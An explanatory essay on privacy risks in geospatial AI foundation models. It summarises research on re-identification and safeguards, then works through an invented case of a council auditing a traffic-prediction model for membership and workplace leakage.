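A geospatial foundation model may be trained on maps, street photographs, journeys and social media posts. Rao, Mai and Gao (2023), in *Building Privacy-Preserving and Secure Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Foundation Models*, warn that combining these sources could link facts that look harmless separately. Someone might upload a picture of a building and ask who lives there. Even if faces in the photographs were blurred, the model could answer from posts in which residents had mentioned the building.

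They propose treating each kind of data differently, for example by adding noise to journeys and blurring street pictures, while checking what the sources reveal when combined. They also suggest using federated learning, limiting the databases and tools a model can reach, filtering malicious requests, and monitoring user feedback for poisoned data. These are research directions, and the paper contains no experiments.

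Three years later, Subramanian and Jain reviewed 52 sources on language models that work with maps and location data. They found good evidence that people can be re-identified from location traces, but most of the proposed safeguards were still concepts and few had been tested in the field. Some safeguards have problems specific to geography. Federated learning is harder when each participant holds a different region, because averaging can erase local patterns. Artificial journeys can protect real people, but they may contain roads and connections that don't exist.

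The audit by Kouam and colleagues can't fill this gap, because they tested models built only to predict movement and left out general language models that hadn't trained on the journeys in question. A buyer of a geospatial base model should therefore ask for leakage tests on that model, including questions that combine a photograph with an address or a name.

### Auditing a traffic-prediction model

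In this invented case, a supplier has eight weeks of navigation records from 60,000 drivers and offers to train a model on them for a city council. Given a car's recent positions, the model will return a probability for each 500-metre square the car might visit next. The council wants to let its contractors query the model. Before training starts, the council and the supplier agree on the following audit.

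The unit held out for testing is the driver. If the supplier held out random journeys instead, a driver's Tuesday commute might be in the test set and an almost identical Wednesday commute in the training set. The model would respond to both in much the same way, so the test would miss the leak.

**Test records.** The supplier excludes 5,000 randomly chosen drivers from the training data and compares them with 5,000 randomly chosen drivers who are in it. Both groups' records cover the same eight weeks, so roadworks and holidays don't create differences between them. For the membership test, the supplier scores a week of each driver's journeys. It then adjusts the score for how predictable the journeys are, using extra models trained with and without that driver's data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) questions whether the usual tests suit sequence models, so the supplier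 also runs a version adapted to such models and reports the stronger result.

A second test matters more, because an attacker must already know someone's journeys to run the first. The supplier gives the model only a driver's home square and a weekday morning, then checks whether the driver's workplace is among the model's top three predictions.

**Threshold.** There is no standard limit. Farzanehfar and colleagues report that a United Nations data centre accepts a re-identification risk of up to 5%, but that figure applies to datasets. The council therefore sets its own limits, including a separate one for the 10% of drivers whose journeys repeat most, because an average across all drivers could hide them. The results are also invented.

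| Test | Limit | Drivers in training | Held-out drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership, all 5,000 | 0.5% detected | 20 (0.4%) | 5 (0.1%) |
| Membership, 500 most repetitive | 1% detected | 15 (3%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Workplace in top three guesses | Gap of 2 points | 41% | 33% |

The model passes the first test and fails the other two. Of the 20 drivers detected, 15 are among the 500 with the most repetitive journeys. The detection rate for drivers outside that group is about what chance would produce.

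The supplier tests how much of the workplace result comes from popular places by guessing, for each driver, the three most common morning destinations of other drivers from the same square. These guesses include the right workplace for 30% of drivers in both groups. The model does three percentage points better than this for held-out drivers because it has learned general patterns. It does a further eight points better for drivers in the training data because it was trained on their records.

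The council refuses to give contractors access to this model. It then asks why they need predictions for individual cars, and learns that they want to know how many vehicles will use each road. The supplier can instead run the model on its own computers and deliver hourly totals. Because these totals are published, they need a separate check. The supplier leaves out squares with only a few cars in an hour, and the council removes sites such as women's refuges, where even a total could do harm.

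If a contractor later shows that it needs individual predictions, the supplier must retrain with differential privacy and state the privacy budget per driver, not per journey. The supplier should also hold out more drivers for the new audit. If it detected three of 500 repetitive drivers, the measured rate would be 0.6%, but the true rate could still be above the council's 1% limit.
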